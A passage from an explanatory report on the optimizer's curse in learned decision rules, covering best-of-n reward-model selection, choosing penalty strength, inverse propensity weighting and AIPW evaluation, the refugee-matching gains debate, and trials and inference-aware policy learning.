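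The methods fail in different ways, so combining them can help, as it did when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty to an ensemble. But adding components does not always help. In the sepsis study, a small numerical network that imitated the doctors could replace the language model. The disagreement filter lowered the small network's prediction-based estimate from 0.77 to 0.71 and hardly changed the language model's, which was 0.68 without the filter and 0.69 with it. Taking the highest conservative value among all 25 treatments, with no proposal step, also gave 0.68. But that rule departed from the doctors so often that the researchers had to cap 92 per cent of its ratios, so the records support its estimate even less.

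The simplest safeguard for best-of-n is a smaller n. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the reward model scored 9.6 points below the combined method on GSM8K at 512 answers, and stopping at the reward model's best n would have recovered 7.8 of those points. On the other two sets, the reward model at its best n beat the combined method at 512, but not the detector alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* also reports that inference-time pessimism struggles to outperform best-of-n with a well-chosen n. A cap on n is therefore a serious alternative whenever a developer has enough questions with known answers to choose it. However, the best n can differ between prompts, and a method that does not deteriorate as n grows is more useful when nobody can check the answers.

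### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The model's own predictions cannot set the strength of a penalty. The three-answer example shows why.

| β in the chi-squared rule | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Average true value | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The average score is always highest with the weakest penalty, which here gives the worst answers. Held-out accuracy does not help in choosing β either, because β changes only which answer is chosen, not the predictions.

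Where outcomes are easy to check, developers can try several degrees of conservatism. On GSM8K, *From Curiosity to Caution* varied the detector's weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (detector only). At 512 answers, accuracy was 71.2 per cent with a weight of 0, 76.0 with 0.4, 80.2 with 0.6, 81.0 with 0.8 and 79.8 with 1. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well. These results are encouraging, but they come from tasks with known answers or an artificial truth. A weight tuned on one task can also be far from the best on another. On BIG-Bench Hard, the detector alone did twice as well at 512 answers as the detector and reward model combined.

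For a medical treatment, checking the outcome of each setting would require a clinical trial. Choosing the setting with the highest offline estimate is no substitute, because picking the highest value again favours errors where data are sparse, and these estimates may depend on only two patients.

For inference-time pessimism, the theoretically recommended β is √(ε²/C), which gives developers a starting point. They can estimate ε² by having people grade a random sample of ordinary answers, but must guess C. In the example, ε² is 0.01 and always giving the good answer has C = 1/0.09 ≈ 11, so β should be about 0.03, the best of the four values in the table. A moderate error in β raises the limit on the loss only slightly. If β is k times the recommended value, the limit is proportional to 1 + k + 1/k, which rises from 3 to 3.5 if β is twice or half the recommended value, and to 11.1 if it is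 ten times too large or too small.

Other methods set a limit without using outcomes. Pei and colleagues set their disagreement threshold so that three-quarters of recorded treatments would pass, and fixed the number of candidates at eight. Conservative Q-learning and conservative objective models have versions in which the developer sets an acceptable gap between the values of recorded and other options, and training adjusts α to meet it. These settings are easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but nothing in the records shows that the 75th percentile is better than the 60th or the 90th.

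A developer can also calculate how the decision changes with the penalty. In the clinic example, with the standard errors used for the lower confidence bounds, the rule picks treatment C if the penalty is below 0.55 standard errors, B between 0.55 and 1.64, and A above that. Doctors can then discuss the treatments themselves. If the rule picks the same treatment for every penalty they consider reasonable, they don't need to choose an exact value.

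## How can the value of the chosen rule be checked?

Trying several penalties shows how the clinic's choice changes, but not how many patients would recover under each rule. The easiest way to estimate that is model-based evaluation, which averages the model's predictions for the options the rule chooses. The plain argmax rule gives everybody treatment C, for which the model predicts 0.75, so the estimated recovery rate is 75 per cent. The true rate is 40 per cent. The error that led the rule to choose C also inflates the estimate, so the estimate is no evidence that the rule works.

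### How researchers evaluate learned rules

Bastani and colleagues searched *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that fit a model to past data, use it to optimise a decision and report the improvement. A keyword search found 875 papers. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to narrow these to 111 from their titles and abstracts, then read those and kept 55. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation.

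| Practice | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|
| evaluated the rule with exactly the model that had chosen it | 35 |
| cited the model's accuracy as a justification | 25 |
| cited stability, for example across resampled data | 19 |
| cited calibration | 7 |
| trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data | 4 |
| reported a confidence interval for the improvement | 9 |

None of the nine intervals accounted for the optimisation, and none of the papers used data from a randomised trial. The search was for papers whose abstracts report an improvement, so 53 out of 55 is not the rate for all research on data-driven decisions. The figure also doesn't show how many of the reported improvements were false.

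### Sample splitting

In sample splitting, analysts choose the rule using one part of the records and evaluate it using another. If the clinic trained a second model on 400 new patients, about four of them would have taken treatment C, and on average 40 per cent of those would have recovered. The second model's estimate for the rule would be imprecise but right on average, because the first model's error came from chance outcomes in four patients who are not in the new sample.

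Splitting the data does not remove an error that both models make. In the ridge-regression example, models trained on separate datasets predicted the same false gain. According to Bastani and colleagues, the most thorough form of splitting uses four samples: one to train the first model, one to optimise the rule, one to train the second model and one to evaluate the rule. Even then, the estimate is correct only if the second model's errors average zero over the options the rule chooses.

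Developers who choose among prompts for a language model have an easier task, because they can run every prompt on every question. To check their choice, they need only questions that were not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in half. It uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure performance, then averages the results over many splits. In the main experiments, the weights are so even that prompts scoring 0.70 and 0.50 get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The result therefore describes a random choice among the prompts and can differ from the performance of the best one.

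Best-of-n allows a similarly direct check, because people can grade the answers it returns to new prompts instead of relying on the reward model's scores.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) needs no outcome model. It uses only the records in which the past choice happens to match the rule's, and gives each a weight of one over its propensity. With N test records and a rule π, the estimated value is

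(1/N) × sum over matching records of yᵢ / p(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Jin and colleagues use in pessimistic policy learning, starts from a model's predictions and uses the matching records to correct them:

(1/N) × [sum over all records of Q(xᵢ,π(xᵢ)) + sum over matching records of (yᵢ − Q(xᵢ,aᵢ)) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)].

A correction occurs with probability p and is divided by p, so for each patient the expected total is

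Q + p × (Q\* − Q)/p = Q\*.

The model's error cancels, however large it is. Setting every prediction to zero turns AIPW into IPW.

Suppose a trial gives each of 100 new patients treatment C with probability 0.2, and the rule under test gives C to everyone. The true recovery rate is 0.40. The table shows three possible trials. In each, exactly 40 per cent of the patients on C recover. Normalised IPW divides by the sum of the weights instead of N.

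| Patients on C | Recovered | IPW | Normalised IPW | AIPW, model predicts 0.75 | AIPW, model predicts 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

In the last row, IPW gives 10 × 5/100 = 0.50. With the inaccurate model, AIPW starts at 0.75, adds 10 × 0.25 × 5/100 = 0.125 for the patients who recovered and subtracts 15 × 0.75 × 5/100 = 0.5625 for those who did not, which gives 0.3125. Over many such trials, the standard deviation is 0.14 for IPW, 0.13 for AIPW with the inaccurate model and 0.11 for AIPW with the accurate one. Both methods average 0.40, whereas model-based evaluation with the inaccurate model gives 0.75 every time.

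Both methods need correct propensities and overlap for the options that the rule takes. Analysts who have to estimate the propensities must also assume unconfoundedness. AIPW is "doubly robust": in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the propensities or the model's predictions are correct. This helps little here, since the model's mistakes may be why the rule was chosen.

The rule also must not depend on the test outcomes, although it may use the test patients' characteristics. If an analyst evaluates a hundred rules on the same test records and reports the best result, the optimizer's curse returns. Finally, one person's outcome must not depend on what other people receive. This assumption is reasonable for most drugs but less so for jobs, because refugees a rule sends to the same city may compete for the same vacancies.

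### Many options, few matches

The more options there are, the fewer records match the rule and the larger their weights become, which reduces the effective sample size. Suppose an agency has placed people at random in K locations, and a new rule sends each location the same share of people as before. The average of one over the propensity is then exactly K, whatever the sizes of the locations. With an outcome rate of V and N test records, the standard error of normalised IPW is about

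√(K × V(1 − V) / N).

For V = 0.34 and N = 1,000, the standard error is 2 percentage points with two locations and 10 with 43. With 43 locations, the 95 per cent interval extends about 19 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 15,000 test records.

Bastani and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, which is enough to train models that look accurate and stable but too little for weighting to show when they are wrong. A precise but wrong estimate of the gain can easily look more convincing than a correct one with a very wide interval.

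### A simulation with nothing to gain

Refugee resettlement is such a case. In 2018, Bansak, Hainmueller and others proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of employment in each location, then chooses placements to maximise predicted employment within the locations' capacities. They evaluated the placements with the same predictions and reported gains of 40 to 75 per cent over existing practice. In 2021, Ahani and others estimated gains of 20 to 40 per cent for a similar system. They also trained many models on resampled records, and these models consistently predicted a gain from the placements.

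Bastani and colleagues tested this kind of evaluation on artificial refugees. They drew the refugees' characteristics from the published statistics and assigned each refugee at random to one of 43 locations, in the proportions of the real data. A refugee's chance of finding work was

½ × (personal factor) + ½ × (location factor).

When every location is full, no placement can change total employment under this formula. Suppose two refugees have personal factors of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations with one place each have factors of 0.5 and 0.1. Sending the first refugee to the first location and the second to the second gives employment chances of 0.55 and 0.15. Swapping them gives 0.35 each. The total is 0.70 in both cases.

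The researchers trained models on 33,000 refugees, optimised the placement of another 1,000, and repeated this 250 times for each of three types of model. All three types were well calibrated and fairly accurate on test data, but any gain they predicted was false.

| Type of model | Gain according to the model that chose the placement | Gain according to models trained on resampled records |
|---|---|---|
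| LASSO, a logistic regression that sets many coefficients to zero | moderate | at least as large |
| honest random forests, one per location | moderate | mostly gone |
| gradient-boosted trees, one per location, as in the 2018 study | around 60 per cent | smaller, but still large |

Resampling fails for two reasons. A resampled dataset contains about 63 per cent of the original records, so a model fitted to it repeats many of the first model's chance errors. The LASSO model also has the wrong form for these data, and every resampled version reproduces the resulting error. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that random forests are safe, because in other set-ups the resampled forests made sizeable errors in both directions. Under other settings of the simulation, LASSO and random forests also produced larger false gains than boosted trees.

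IPW was correct on average but too imprecise to be useful, which fits the calculation above. A false gain of 60 per cent on an employment rate of 34 per cent is about 20 percentage points, roughly how far an IPW estimate from 1,000 refugees can be off by chance.

### The gains re-estimated on real placements

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both groups before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They re-estimated the gains with weighted methods on records from Global Refuge, one of the largest American resettlement agencies. They used the exact models and placements of the 2018 study, and also new models for everyone the agency placed in 2016.

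Their main estimates assume that refugees' job prospects did not affect where the agency placed them, so that a location's propensity is its share of past placements. They base this assumption on checks of the data and conversations with the agency. They also estimated propensities from the refugees' characteristics. A third estimator, AIPW-local, replaces the propensity with the share of matches among the people the rule sends to each location.

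The table shows estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The estimates use propensities based on past shares. Actual employment was about 34 per cent. "Pooled" means the algorithm treats all locations with less than 1 per cent of placements as one location and distributes people among them at random.

| Placement | Model-based | IPW | AIPW | AIPW-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
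| 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) |
| 2018 study, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |
| new models, all placed together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| new models, all placed together, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 10.1 (2.7 to 17.5) |
| new models, placed on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.0 (1.0 to 15.0) |
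| new models, placed on arrival, pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) | 12.4 (5.0 to 19.8) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the gains are consistent in size and statistically significant in most cases. They report 30 weighted estimates, including the versions with estimated propensities. All are positive, and 21 are higher than the corresponding model-based figure. Six of the intervals include zero, and a seventh begins at 0.000. If the gains were false, like the one in the simulation, the weighted estimates would have been scattered around zero, so these results are good evidence that matching would have helped.

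The estimates are weaker evidence about the size of the effect. They range from 1.6 to 20.7 points and are far from independent, since they reuse the same arrivals. AIPW-local gives the same result whichever propensities the analyst uses, so four of its ten results are repeats. For the new models with placement on arrival, switching to estimated propensities raised the IPW estimate from 8.9 to 17.8 points, although the records and the placement stayed the same. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the agency placed each person independently, but it placed families together.

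The data are also too weak to support the claim that the winner's curse did not drive the original result. For the 2018 placement, the AIPW estimate is 3.6 points lower than the model's, but its interval is compatible with the model having overestimated by nearly 18 points or underestimated by about 10. The pooled version gives clearer results, but it is a slightly different rule.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models' predictions were not too optimistic, because regularisation flattens predictions and makes the best matches look less good than they are. This argument holds if the flattening is similar at every location. In the ridge-regression example, the model flattened its predictions for only one location, which produced the false gain. Whether regularisation makes an estimate conservative therefore depends on the data for each location.

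Bastani and colleagues showed that model-based evaluation can produce large, stable estimates of gains when there are none, though they say this does not prove the real algorithms ineffective. Bansak and colleagues showed that, for one agency's refugees, estimates that correct the model's errors also indicate a gain. Their result doesn't establish that model-based evaluation would be accurate on a different dataset.

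### Trials and small deployments

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the new rule or to existing practice and compares their outcomes. It needs no outcome model, and every person's outcome contributes to the comparison because the researchers randomise between two policies instead of dozens of options.

Switzerland is testing refugee matching in this way. Immigration Policy Lab (2019), the group that developed the algorithm, had estimated from past records that using it would raise employment among asylum seekers from 15 to 26 per cent. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to test algorithmic asylum placement* describes a plan to place 1,000 people by algorithm and another 1,000 at random. If the estimate were right, the trial would almost certainly detect the gain, since the difference of 11 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.8 points. A true gain of 3 points would be less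 than two standard errors and might go undetected. IPW on 2,000 randomly placed people would have a standard error of about 5 points, because with 26 cantons, few of them would land in the canton the algorithm would have chosen.

The trial is slow because the algorithm is designed to improve employment after three years. Stanford HAI reports that the trial has run since 2020 and that about half of the asylum seekers in it receive a recommendation. The Global Compact on Refugees' undated *GeoMatch* page reports that the outcomes of more than 1,000 families were not yet ready for analysis. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023, updated March 2024) quotes the responsible Swiss minister on a predicted increase in employment but does not report a measured increase.

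A small deployment can reveal a large error much sooner. If the clinic gave treatment C to 20 patients, about eight would recover, whereas the model predicts 15. If the true recovery rate were 75 per cent, eight or fewer patients would recover in less than one in a thousand groups of 20, so the clinic could stop. But 20 patients are too few to show whether a rule is a few percentage points better than existing practice. Without a control group, a change in the kind of patients who arrive could also look like an effect of the rule. A small pilot of refugee placement would not show what happens when an algorithm places everyone and the best-matched cities run out of suitable jobs.

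### Rules whose gains can be confirmed

If a rule's gain is too uncertain to confirm, analysts can look for a different rule. The three researchers who ran the refugee simulation had proposed a way to do this a year earlier (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*). Their method selects a rule using both its expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error of its IPW estimate.

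The rule may assign options with probabilities. Let wᵢ be the rule's probability of the recorded option divided by its propensity. The estimated gain over the logging policy is then the average of

yᵢ(wᵢ − 1).

For people whose probabilities the rule leaves unchanged, wᵢ is 1 and the term is zero, so they add no noise.

Suppose a trial gave two treatments with equal probability to two groups of 1,000 patients. The better treatment raises recovery from 45 to 55 per cent in the first group, but only from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent in the second. Giving everyone the better treatment gains 2.75 points over the trial's even mixture, with an expected z-score of 1.74. Giving it only to the first group, and leaving the second on the mixture, gains 2.5 points with an expected z-score of 2.24, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Including the second group lowers the z-score because it adds only a tenth as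 much gain as the first group but the same amount of noise.

The researchers applied their method to a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 pharmacy patients to receive one of 22 text messages reminding them to get a flu vaccination, or no message. They trained random forests on 474,667 patients and tested the rules on 203,429 others. According to the model, choosing the message with the highest prediction for each patient would raise the vaccination rate by 20 per cent. The IPW estimate was 3.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The rule's choice matched the random assignment for only about 4.5 per cent of patients.

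A rule from the new method produced a similar estimated increase, which was significant at the 95 per cent level. It gave 47 per cent of patients a fixed message and chose at random among a few messages for the others. A more cautious rule, which randomised for everyone, produced only half the increase, but the result was significant at the 99 per cent level. The model also greatly overestimated the value of these rules, so they still had to be tested on held-out patients.

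Bastani and colleagues label the two rules by the tests they passed. In practice, analysts would have to choose one rule before seeing the results, so the researchers suggest fixing in advance how much variance a change may add for each unit of expected gain.

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) instead chooses the rule with the highest lower confidence bound. If the margin is large enough for the bounds to hold for all candidate rules at once, analysts can also report the chosen rule's bound as a lower limit on its value, even though they used the bounds to choose it.

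A rule with a larger estimated gain can have a smaller lower limit if its standard error is also larger. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (2024) reports an estimated gain of $1,290 per person from treating everyone in its application, with a standard error of $348 and a 95 per cent lower limit of $718. A targeted rule with an estimate of $1,350 and a standard error of $450 would have a lower limit of $610. An agency that has to justify its choice with the existing data might reasonably treat everyone, while one that can afford a trial could test the targeted rule.
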